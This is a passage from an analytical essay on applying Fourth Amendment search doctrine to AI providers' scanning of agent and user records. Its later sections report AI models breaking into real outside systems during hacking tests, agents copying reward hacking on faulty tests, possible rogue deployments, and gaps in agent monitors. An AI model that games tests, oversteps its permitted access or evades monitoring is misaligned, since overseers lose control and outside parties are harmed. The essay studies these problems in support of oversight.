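The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan answered for the majority that a short period protects nobody when officials can pick it, with hindsight, from a record of everyone's movements. The same applies to agent records, because a provider that reads only ten minutes of the law firm's log has still chosen those minutes from everything the firm did.

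Chatrie called the first step, the request for every phone in the area, a general warrant. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, argued that tight limits on time and space make that step particular enough, but thought the constitutionality of the second step was unclear. Justice Jackson disagreed with Kerr about whether there had been a search at all. She was sure that the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers could ask for more data without giving a magistrate a reason. At the second step, officers received the movements of nine users, three of whom had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. So a person who accepts a broad first search can still insist on a fresh reason before anyone looks more closely at the people it turns up.

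Lower courts have been stricter about the first step. *3rd party doctrine* (Cushing, 2026), a collection of Techdirt blog posts, reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi declared geofence warrants unconstitutional in 2024. A magistrate judge in Mississippi then rejected four FBI requests for "tower dumps", the records of every phone that connected to a particular mobile phone mast, and a second federal judge upheld the rejection in 2026.

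Judges disagree about keyword warrants as well. Pennsylvania police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. According to AI CERTs, Google returned 57 results, including two from the internet address of John Kurtz, who was later convicted of that assault and others. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court found no expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected searches. A dissenting justice objected that such warrants make a company scan its entire user database. The Pennsylvania ruling may not last, because *Chatrie* came six months later and weakened the idea that people lose their privacy by sharing data with a company. *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (Aldrete, 2026) reports that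 in October Google was fighting a keyword warrant in a Las Vegas homicide case.

Whatever the law turns out to be, the Pennsylvania search terms were good evidence, because few people have an innocent reason to look up a private person's address in the week before someone attacks her there. A keyword is stronger evidence when people rarely search for it innocently, so an address is far stronger evidence than "ransomware".

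### Warrants for AI chats

Police have begun to ask for AI records too. In 2025 the suspected administrator of several dark web sites told an undercover federal agent in a chat that he or she used ChatGPT, and shared examples of prompts and answers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) reports that the government used two "unique, specific" prompts to get a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account. Forbes, as cited by Gizmodo, described it as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. The prompts seem unrelated to the alleged crimes, which involved a child abuse website.

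The prompts were well suited to finding one account among hundreds of millions, but the reason for suspicion came from the undercover conversation. The government also asked for details of the person's other conversations with ChatGPT. It is fair to ask for a separate reason for that request, because knowing who wrote two harmless prompts does not show what else the account contains.

Stanford CIS (2026) argues that AI prompts and answers are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on government access to messages that companies hold. It also argues that the government took the same view in its application to OpenAI. The law firm Perkins Coie says it is still an open question whether the Fourth Amendment also protects them. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on police requests that American authorities need valid legal process to obtain user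 data, except in emergencies.

### Is a score a reason?

A classifier's score is specific to a particular record, so it seems to meet half of the *Terry* standard. But a reviewer who sees only "0.93" can't tell what the agent or the user did.

*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) tests whether probability alone can establish probable cause, using an imaginary machine called the Contraband Detector that predicts which homes contain illegal weapons and is right 80% of the time. The machine draws on more than a hundred variables but displays only an address, so the police cannot tell a judge why it flagged that home. If probability alone were enough, the judge should sign the warrant, and could eventually let the machine issue warrants by itself.

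Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, because the police must explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing. The judge can then compare their explanation with the best innocent one and check that it fits with legal values other than accuracy. He would let officers use a machine's output as one fact among others, much as they use a drug dog's alert, but only if a person can understand how the output relates to the case.

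Other scholars, including Max Minzner and Erica Goldberg, want courts to pay more attention to measured success rates. Their position has merit, because an experienced officer can make almost any behaviour sound suspicious, and nobody usually checks how often that officer's suspicions have proved right. Stated reasons can also hide the real ones. *probable cause* (Cushing, 2026) discusses a 404 Media investigation which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. An officer who then mentions a broken tail light has not given the real reason for the stop. An outsider can at least audit a tested error rate.

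The Supreme Court has come close to accepting a track record as a reason to search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), it held that if a drug dog has passed a proper test in controlled conditions, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause, although the defendant may challenge the dog's reliability. The dog can't explain its alert, but everyone knows the alert is supposed to mean that it smells drugs, and an officer can look for an innocent cause. The Contraband Detector's output also has a meaning, but it gives no clue about where an error might come from.

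That clue matters because an error rate is an average over many different cases. In the example from the section on scanning everything, when both checks flag a session, they are correct about 15% of the time. The breach lawsuit makes each check ten times as likely to err on the law firm's files, so together they flag 0.5% of the firm's harmless sessions. If the firm is no more likely than anyone else to do harm, harmful sessions with both flags make up less than 0.001% of its work. A double flag at this firm is then correct about 0.17% of the time, or once in nearly 600 flags. The provider's published figure of 15% would be accurate on average but almost useless for deciding whether to open this firm's record.

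An explanation could correct this at once. If the flag comes with a note that the files contain stolen passwords, a reviewer who knows the firm is handling a breach case will see the obvious innocent reason for them. The statistical alternative is to measure error rates separately for such firms. Providers should do that where they can, but they will never have enough data for every unusual kind of work.

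Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, answered that Brennan-Marquez had a good argument about probable cause but used an imaginary detector that concealed flaws in his reasoning about machines. Selbst also argued that an explanation has to answer a particular question. Here, a reviewer needs to know which passage to read and what it might show, not how billions of numbers inside a model produced a score of 0.93.

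Many scanners are now language models that can write out an answer to that question, but a fluent answer may have little to do with what produced the score, as with the officer's story. A provider should therefore require the scanner to identify an act or passage that a person can find in the log, and should track how often such flags prove correct. Reviewers can then check the log for a mistake in a single case and use the track record to judge whether the scanner deserves attention at all.

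### Three triggers for one agent record

Suppose now that the law firm's agent has sorted the emails and then runs a command that would send 38 of them to a server. Three triggers for this record, from weak to strong, could read:

- **A topic word.** "The record contains the word *ransomware*."
- **A score with a stated category.** "The scanner rated this session 0.93 for theft of login details because of the text at step 212. Reviewers confirmed 15% of last quarter's flags at this level."
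- **A specific act outside the task.** "At step 431 the agent tried to send 38 client emails to an outside server. The instructions were to sort the emails, and they mention no such server."

The table gives a reasonable set of permissions for each. They are stricter than they would be for a biological weapon, where the harm could justify acting on weaker evidence, as Ginsburg's remark about a bomb suggests.

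| Stage | Topic word | Score with a stated category | Specific act outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | No longer than usual | Keep the flagged passage until a reviewer has decided | Keep this task's record until the inquiry ends |
| Automated scanning | A second check of the same session | A check of the account's recent sessions for the same category | A check of the firm's other sessions for the same server |
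| Human reading | None | The flagged passage and the steps around it, without the firm's name | The instructions, the command, and what the agent read just before it |
| Action against the account or agent | None | Hold a dangerous step until a reviewer has looked | Block the transfer, pause the agent and tell the firm |
| Referral | None | None | None on this fact alone |

The word "ransomware" is such a weak trigger because lawyers, journalists and worried office managers all write about it. It takes little effort to have software check these records again, but a person who read them all would mostly be reading about people harmed by ransomware.

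With the score, hiding the firm's name makes it harder for the reviewer to act on favouritism or a grudge, as long as the passage itself doesn't reveal the name. The reviewer can decide whether the text looks like theft before knowing whose it is. If the reviewer needs to know that the firm is handling a breach case, the provider can disclose that and still withhold the name.

Even the strongest trigger shows only that something went wrong at step 431. The cause could be the lawyer, a planted email or the agent itself. The trigger therefore justifies stopping the transfer and reading enough to find the cause, but not suspending the firm. If the reviewer finds that the agent was following instructions in a planted email, the provider has no further reason to investigate the lawyer. If the lawyer told the agent to send the emails to a competitor under a false name, that new fact can justify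 a further step. Passing the case to the police requires a still higher standard, such as the one OpenAI sets for its own referrals.

Reviewers should write down the trigger before opening a record, because if they write it down afterwards they will be tempted to include what the search found.

### Something has to be watching

A trigger for AI agents depends on monitoring that began before there was any suspicion, just as McFadden was already patrolling downtown Cleveland when he noticed the two men. To detect that the transfer at step 431 was outside the task, software had to read the instructions and compare the agent's commands with them, and it must do the same for every other firm's agent. The third trigger gives a person the best reason to open a record, but it requires more scanning of everybody than a search for the word "ransomware" does.

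A provider can avoid scanning people without a reason by waiting for outside triggers, such as a victim's complaint or an alert from the firm's own network. But it then usually learns of the harm after it has happened, and some victims never find out.

McFadden was looking for shoplifters and pickpockets, but he recognised a likely robbery because an experienced detective can notice things that aren't on his list. A trigger detects only what somebody thought to describe. If the provider lists "connections to unfamiliar servers", it will miss an agent that hides the same emails in a document on the firm's usual file-sharing service. If it widens the list to "any unusual behaviour", almost every record qualifies and staff are back to choosing for themselves, as Halifax's messengers did. It is better to combine a narrow list with random samples to look for gaps, though staff will still read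 some records that nobody had reason to suspect.

The most complete protection against a bad trigger is to hold no data that it could expose. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The change makes a robber who carries a phone into a bank harder to identify, but it also protects the people in the church next door from having their location data searched.

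## Does a scan intrude on anyone if only a machine reads?

A scan that no person reads intrudes less than a search by staff, but most of the scans that AI providers run still intrude on someone. The best legal argument to the contrary comes from the law on drug-sniffing dogs. In three cases, the US Supreme Court held that a test isn't a search, and so needs no suspicion, if it can reveal only something that nobody has a right to possess. An AI scanner that reports only a category of serious misuse looks like such a test.

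### Tests that reveal only contraband

In *United States v. Place* (1983), Justice O'Connor reasoned that police can have a dog sniff a traveller's luggage without opening it, and that the sniff exposes none of the innocent things inside. A year later, *United States v. Jacobsen* applied similar reasoning to a chemical test. FedEx employees had opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents, who tested a trace of it. The test could reveal no arguably private fact except whether the powder was cocaine, so the Court held that it was not a search.

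In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that police could walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car stopped for speeding without any reason to suspect the driver of another offence. One state trooper had done this while another wrote the driver a warning ticket. The dog alerted at the boot, officers found marijuana there, and the driver was sentenced to 12 years in prison. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, distinguished the case from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had pointed a thermal imager at a house to find a marijuana grower's lamps. Using the imager was a search because it could also detect lawful activity, such as the hour at which someone takes a bath.

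*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* used these cases to design a "crime-sniffing algorithm". The algorithm would analyse only data that the government had obtained lawfully, recognise only illegal activity, and seldom be wrong. No person would see anything until the algorithm had established probable cause. The note points out that a dog also smells perfume and dirty laundry, but these mean nothing to the dog and it never reports them. By the same reasoning, software that processes the law firm's emails all day without flagging anything has revealed nothing to anyone.

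### Where the likeness breaks down

Cocaine is the same substance whoever is carrying it, but an AI scanner has to judge what a text means. A list of stolen passwords could belong to a thief or be an exhibit in a law firm's data breach case. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a Texas Law Review article on the software behind police cameras, describes the same difficulty in judging behaviour. The software can mistake a loving hug for an assault because only the context distinguishes them. A scanner that uses context makes fewer such mistakes, but it has to process more private material.

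Much of what a scanner flags is also legal to possess. Anthropic's first classifier system flagged 26% of a set of expert chemistry questions, which are legal to ask. Images of child sexual abuse are the closest equivalent in AI traffic to cocaine, because possessing them is itself a crime. A contraband-only rule could perhaps cover a scanner that found only those images, but not one that looks for "cyber misuse", because that category includes many of the words and commands that security staff use at work.

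A provider can also quickly add a category to its scanner without its customers noticing, whereas a handler has to retrain a dog before it can find a new drug. In 2021, Apple planned to scan users' images for signs of child abuse, but it delayed the plan after privacy advocates objected that the system could lead to tracking of other content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*.

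The possibility of change matters because the rulings in the dog cases depend on what a test can reveal. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court said that "whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds", since an officer can't know the results in advance. The dog's sniff doesn't count as a search because it could never have revealed the traveller's letters. A language model used as a scanner could reveal almost anything in the text it processes, and only its instructions and the software around it limit it to a list.

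Dogs make mistakes too, as Justice Souter wrote in his dissent in *Caballes*: "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction." One appeals court had trusted a dog with a false-positive rate between 7% and 38%. A study that Illinois itself cited found rates from 12.5% to 60% in artificial tests, depending on the length of the search. Stevens answered that the record contained no evidence of such errors, and that the driver had not claimed a mistaken alert by itself reveals anything private.

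The Court returned to reliability in *Florida v. Harris*, which lets judges presume probable cause from a properly tested dog's alert. The Court set no minimum accuracy. The alert has to lead a reasonable person to think that a search would turn up evidence, and whether it does depends heavily on where officers take the dog. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars that carry drugs and to 12.5% of cars that don't. If one car in ten carries drugs, about 44% of the alerts are right. If officers walk the same dog past every car in a garage where one in a thousand carries drugs, fewer than 1% of the alerts are right.

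Souter worried about that kind of sweep. He warned that if a dog sniff is not a search, the Fourth Amendment would not stop police from taking dogs through parking garages or along pavements full of pedestrians. An AI scanner that checks everyone already does the same. The first check in the hypothetical provider's system wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless sessions, a far lower error rate than that of the dogs Souter described, but only 0.19% of its flags are right.

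Where the dog sniffs also matters. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers took a drug dog onto the land immediately around a house, and the Court held that this was a search because they had physically intruded on private property. The dogs in *Place* and *Caballes* smelled air that had already drifted out of a bag or a car, whereas an AI scanner reads the contents. The algorithm in *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* would not have read the content of emails, so even that paper's defence of machine searches does not extend to the law firm's agent record.

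*Jardines* also shows a drawback of the newer arrangements that leave the text in the customer's own storage. They give the customer more control over the stored copy, but the provider's software now runs inside the customer's systems, much as the dog in *Jardines* sniffed on the homeowner's property. The law firm has at least agreed to this, as the homeowner had not, but the firm's client may not know the software is there.

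### When software finds a match and nobody looks

American courts have dealt most directly with machine reading in cases about child abuse images. A Google employee looks at an image, confirms what it shows and labels it. Software then computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the image, and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload.

In June 2015 Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails. Google sent them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. No Google employee had opened the images. The report labelled each one "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a young child. An agent in San Diego opened the files without a warrant and described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found thousands more images, and a judge sentenced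 Wilson to 11 years in prison.

The government defended the agent's action under the private-search doctrine, which lets police repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they go no further. It argued that Google's scan was as good as a "full-color, high-definition view" of the images.

The Ninth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, rejected that argument in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and vacated the conviction. Judge Berzon relied on a 1980 case in which FBI agents had screened films that came in boxes with descriptions of their contents. The Supreme Court had ruled against the agents because reading a label is not the same as watching the film. The "A1" label gave even less detail than those boxes. The agent in *Wilson* had to open the files to learn how many children they showed, what was happening and where.

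Berzon also rejected the comparison with the cocaine test in *Jacobsen*. That field test shows only whether a substance is cocaine, but the Ninth Circuit had earlier held that a full laboratory analysis of a drug is different because it can reveal private facts. Opening an image is more like the laboratory analysis. The government did not argue that Wilson had no privacy interest in contraband images, so the court did not decide whether the dog cases would have justified the agent in opening them.

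The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) also required a warrant, and the Fourth Circuit did so in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way in 2018 and 2020, reasoning that exact hash matching is so accurate that police learn nothing new by looking. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026, reasoning that Google had used a computer to save one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded (opinion excerpted in the blog post *CA11*).

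Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) dealt with software that also flags altered copies and videos that only partly match. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and they declined to do so. They upheld the conviction anyway, because a magistrate had told the detective that he didn't need a warrant. In *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), a case about a Snapchat video, the petitioner asked the US Supreme Court to take up hash matches, and the Court scheduled the petition for discussion on 28 September.

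An AI classifier's flag is weaker than any of these matches. Even the courts most favourable to the police relied on near certainty that an employee had already seen an identical file. When a classifier flags the law firm's session as possible login theft, nobody has seen that session or an identical one.

The rulings also complicate the case against scanning, because a critic who says that scanning is just as bad as reading may be helping the police argue that they need no warrant. The courts that protect users most do so by holding that the software's match took away only part of their privacy. If a machine's scan counted as a full reading by Google's staff, the police could repeat that reading without a warrant. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, has similarly argued that data people expose only to automated systems should keep its legal protection.

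### Does privacy need a person on the other side?

Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, argued that computers can sift communications without invading anyone's privacy, because people lose privacy only when another person learns something. Kerr similarly argues that a Fourth Amendment search occurs when a human sees the data.

There is a good case that a scan doesn't intrude on anyone if only a machine reads. People want privacy mostly because of what others might do with the information. A neighbour could gossip about a law firm's client, and the other side in a lawsuit could exploit the firm's strategy. Software that checks an email, finds nothing and keeps nothing does neither. Spam filters process enormous amounts of private mail, and hardly anyone feels exposed by them.

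The opposing view is that being sorted and acted on by a machine is itself a harm. Suppose the scanner misreads the firm's exhibits and stops its agent the night before a filing deadline. No person has read the client's letters, but software has searched them, classed the firm with suspected thieves and held up its work. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* supports part of this view by describing machine vision as an active process. The software compares everything in the picture with patterns it has learned, unlike an officer glancing at a screen.

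Chatrie's lawyer made a similar argument to the Supreme Court about Google's location database, which covered more than 500 million users. He said "there was a search of every single account", even though the first batch of results was anonymous, according to Rev's *Geofence Warrant Hearing*. The Court did not rule on that argument.

A defender of Posner could reply that a missed deadline is not an injury to privacy, since a software crash could have caused the same harm. That seems right, and it affects the remedy. Better accuracy and a quick appeal would solve the deadline problem, but they would not help a client who objects to anyone going through the letters. The provider still has to justify the missed deadline, even if it is not a privacy injury.

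Posner's view is harder to apply to language models than to older software. A language model with access to a letter can summarise it, infer that the writer is ill, or answer whatever its operator asks next, whereas a spam filter can't describe a letter it has let through. If the provider keeps the text for 30 days, somebody could question the model about it during that time, and it would then no longer be true that nobody has learned anything.

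The claim is therefore strongest when the scanner keeps no data from the sessions it passes and can report only what is on a fixed list. In the running example, the first check passes 99.5% of harmless sessions. Under those conditions, it is hard to say what the users of those sessions have lost, beyond any unease that makes them write less freely. But to detect attacks divided among many sessions, a provider has to keep data, which weakens the claim.

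### What a category and a severity give away

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. This is much better than letting staff open the file, and they learn very little from a single alert.

A series of alerts can tell employees more than a single alert can. Stevens could treat a dog's mistaken alert as revealing nothing private, since the dog may be reacting to the traces of cocaine found on much of the country's cash. But a classifier's mistakes tend to depend on the subject of the work. In the running example, the breach lawsuit raises the law firm's false alerts from one every four years to 25 a year. An employee who saw 25 alerts for login theft from one small firm could reasonably guess that it had a client with a data breach, perhaps before the client had told anyone. That is a lawful secret, like the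 hour at which someone bathes in *Kyllo*, so the system is not a contraband-only test, even though no text leaves the customer's storage.

A provider can reduce this leakage by grouping repeated alerts about the same material into one and withholding the customer's name until the alerts pass a preset threshold. It should also publish the list of categories and announce additions before they take effect, because reporting only the category is a weak limit if the provider can add categories without notice.

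Under the dog cases, a sniff that isn't a search needs no justification. A provider can depart from this all-or-nothing rule and treat a category-only scan as a small intrusion that needs a modest reason. A scan for help with biological weapons would easily have one, but a scan for shared passwords probably wouldn't.

*Wilson* is a better guide than the dog cases to what should happen after an alert. The label "cyber misuse, high severity" reveals less about the law firm's session than "A1" revealed about Wilson's images, but it can still be a good reason to look further. Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* quotes a passage in which the Second Circuit thought that a hash match might well give police probable cause for a warrant. Likewise, an alert may justify asking the firm to explain the flagged passage. If the provider then wants to read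 the passage, it would be the first outsider to do so, and it should need a reason that covers that passage and nothing more.

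## Should agents be watched more closely than their users?

A provider has good reason to monitor agents continuously and to look closely at users only after a trigger. Agents have little privacy to lose, and they can fail without any earlier grounds for suspicion. But in practice monitoring an agent is hard to separate from monitoring its user, because the agent's record consists largely of what the user typed and gave it to read.

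### The case for watching agents all the time

Most objections to suspicionless searches are about the person searched, so they hardly apply to an agent. The provider can use software to check every command an agent issues without wronging the agent, and doesn't need evidence against it first.

Agents also act too quickly for a complaint to be a useful trigger. In one 2026 incident, a Claude model put harmful software online during a test, and 15 outside systems ran it in the about an hour it was available, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Someone reviewing the record the next morning could have explained the damage but not prevented it. Since penalties hardly deter an agent, monitoring has to catch the act itself, preferably before it takes effect.

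A fault in one agent is likely to be in its copies too, whereas one employee's theft is little evidence about the rest of the staff. In another of the incidents, the agent attacked the same real company in each of four separate runs of one test.

A clean history is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that some agents in use inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone's knowledge, and might have had a motive to do so. If that is right, a provider that waits for an agent to look suspicious before monitoring it may be too late to prevent a rogue deployment.

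### What OpenAI found among its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. After each session, a model reviews everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning and tool use. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time.

The system had reviewed tens of millions of records in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent consistently pursuing hidden aims ("coherent scheming").

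These numbers make continuous monitoring look practical. A thousand alerts is at most about one per 10,000 records, and about seven a day over five months, which a small team can read carefully.

The results are less informative about what the monitor missed. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, so matching their reports is a fairly easy test, and it doesn't cover the failures that matter most, which neither employees nor the monitor would spot.

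One of the system's researchers replied to this objection that current models tend to reveal their plans in their written reasoning, so the monitor should notice an agent considering how to evade it. The researcher also called testing the monitor against deliberate attacks a high priority. Critics also worried that OpenAI was using its latest model to check on itself. OpenAI reviews each record several times with different monitors, including older models, which helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

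OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups. METR tested the company's monitoring in October and estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring (Cross, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, 2026). For a broader group of internal agents, running on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was only 75% to 94% (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). A company can therefore monitor nearly all of its coding agents' traffic and still leave as much as a quarter of its strongest agents' traffic unmonitored.

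Unlike most providers, OpenAI was also the employer and the customer, because its staff were using a work tool on the company's own projects. It could therefore let a monitor read every word without exposing another company's secrets. The same monitoring at the law firm could expose its client's secrets to the provider.

### Incidents that the monitoring missed

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that each model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests. None of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, but some continued despite strong evidence that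 their targets were real, which Anthropic judged reckless.

Little of Anthropic's monitoring at the time covered tests like these. The company was reviewing its internal coding agents' records after the fact and watching some high-risk tests in real time. For most tests, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

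Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching its records, not through any of this monitoring. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start its search on 23 July, and the next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

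The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed one set of records. Anthropic found that set in August, while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company therefore took about three months to discover one break-in and about seven to discover another, and it had begun the search because of another company's accident.

A random sample would probably not have done much better. The first three incidents took up six of the 141,006 runs. A 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of those six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Sampling works far better for common faults. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK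 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of ten of those runs would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records. Software first picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic could do this because it had kept the records and because so many of them came from its own tests and training. Searching customers' records in the same way would have been much harder to justify.

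Since the incidents, Anthropic has added software that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company ran them on the incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors with these failures in mind, so they may do less well on new kinds of failure.

Anthropic's August risk report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. METR staff reviewed part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring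 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, which counts in its favour. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and did not examine the monitoring itself, and outsiders cannot judge the withheld examples. One monitoring gap is public knowledge. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the risk report's contents, which include a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

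Good software can also fail when people mishandle its alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Searches that reach bystanders

The closest parallel in American law to a continuously watched agent is a person on parole, who has left prison early on certain conditions. In *Samson v. California* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed officers to search people on parole without a warrant or any suspicion. In *United States v. Knights* (2001), it held that officers need only reasonable suspicion to search the home of someone on probation, which is court-ordered supervision, often in place of prison. In both cases the Court decided that the government's interest in supervising these people and preventing new crimes outweighed their reduced expectation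 of privacy.

The reasoning fits agents reasonably well. Both rulings rest on a person's status, so officers don't have to show that the person is likely to offend again. A provider can similarly watch an agent because of what it is and what it can do. The agent hasn't been convicted of anything, but it doesn't have the family life or reputation that make constant supervision a hardship for a person.

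But people on parole usually live with others. *The Surveillance of System-Adjacent Individuals*, a 2026 law review article by Hinds, a law professor and former public defender, describes how these searches reach relatives and housemates who are not under supervision. It begins with a composite scene based on clients' experiences. A 16-year-old listens as a parole officer walks through the family home, writes down its exits, and explains that officers may arrive at any time and search without suspicion. Only the father is on parole, but the whole household now lives under those terms. The searches also reach people who share a computer or phone with someone under supervision.

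Hinds's main proposal is that if officers search a home or device without a warrant because one person is under supervision, prosecutors should normally not be able to use the evidence against anyone else who lives there or shares the device. Courts have routinely allowed prosecutors to do so, and Hinds thinks they have given the housemates' own rights too little weight.

A user is more exposed than a housemate, who may at least have a separate bedroom. Almost everything in the law firm's agent record came from the lawyer or the client. Hinds also lists consent and acceptance of a known risk among the obstacles housemates face when they challenge a search. The firm would face similar arguments because it agreed to the provider's terms and chose to use the agent.

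Hinds's proposal translates into a useful rule for providers. If software checking an agent for misbehaviour finds something embarrassing or suspicious about the user, the provider should not act against the user unless it has a separate trigger that would have justified looking at the user in the first place. Without this rule, a provider could call any search of its customers "agent monitoring", much as Indianapolis could have justified a drug checkpoint by adding a licence check.

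The rule would require the provider to ignore some real wrongdoing. For example, a reviewer who opens a record to investigate a deleted folder might see that the lawyer has been overcharging the client, and the provider would do nothing about it. That seems acceptable for overcharging but would be indefensible for a plan to kill someone, so the rule needs an exception for grave and immediate danger.

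It also does nothing for people about whom the search finds nothing. Hinds acknowledges the same gap in the proposal for housemates. Most of them will never be charged, so they will never have any evidence to exclude, even though an officer has been in their bedroom. To protect people in that position, including the firm's client, a provider has to limit what it reads as well as how it uses that information.

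### When a neighbour cheats

Being close to a wrongdoer can be good evidence about an agent, even though it is poor evidence against a person. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

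In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose a provider runs a similar network and discovers one cheat, which six other agents have seen. At these rates, checking those six would turn up two or three more cheats, while the other 249 agents would include about five. A check on a neighbour is therefore 22 times as likely to find a cheat as a check on any other agent. The six checks would find about a third of the remaining cheats, but each new one would give the provider more neighbours to check. The rate for a single cheat's neighbours may be somewhat below 44%, because that figure includes agents with several cheating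 neighbours.

This is a sound trigger for agents, because Vaid's other experiments show that seeing a cheat leads agents to copy it. In small teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. A provider that rejects a cheat should therefore still check every agent that saw it.

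The experiments also suggest that the extra scrutiny could reasonably end with the session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

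A provider could also respond by warning agents about a faulty test, without reading any records. When the honest agents in the networks posted such warnings, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first cheat, compared with 30% when the honest agents said nothing.

Cheating by a neighbour would not be a useful trigger for every model. The agents in the networks all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so there would be almost no reason to check it after a neighbour cheated. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and nobody knows whether agents sorting emails would copy one another as readily.

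Now suppose that one lawyer at a firm has fabricated evidence, and that 44% of lawyers who work closely with a fabricator do the same. The percentage is the same as before, but searching the lawyer's six closest colleagues on that basis would be guilt by association, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Ybarra*.

Part of the difference is that the six agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, so one agent's response to a cheat is strong evidence of how another will respond. Lawyers differ in ways that an average conceals. The larger difference is the harm a mistaken check does. An honest agent loses nothing, whereas an honest lawyer has had strangers look through confidential files and may have to live with colleagues' suspicions.

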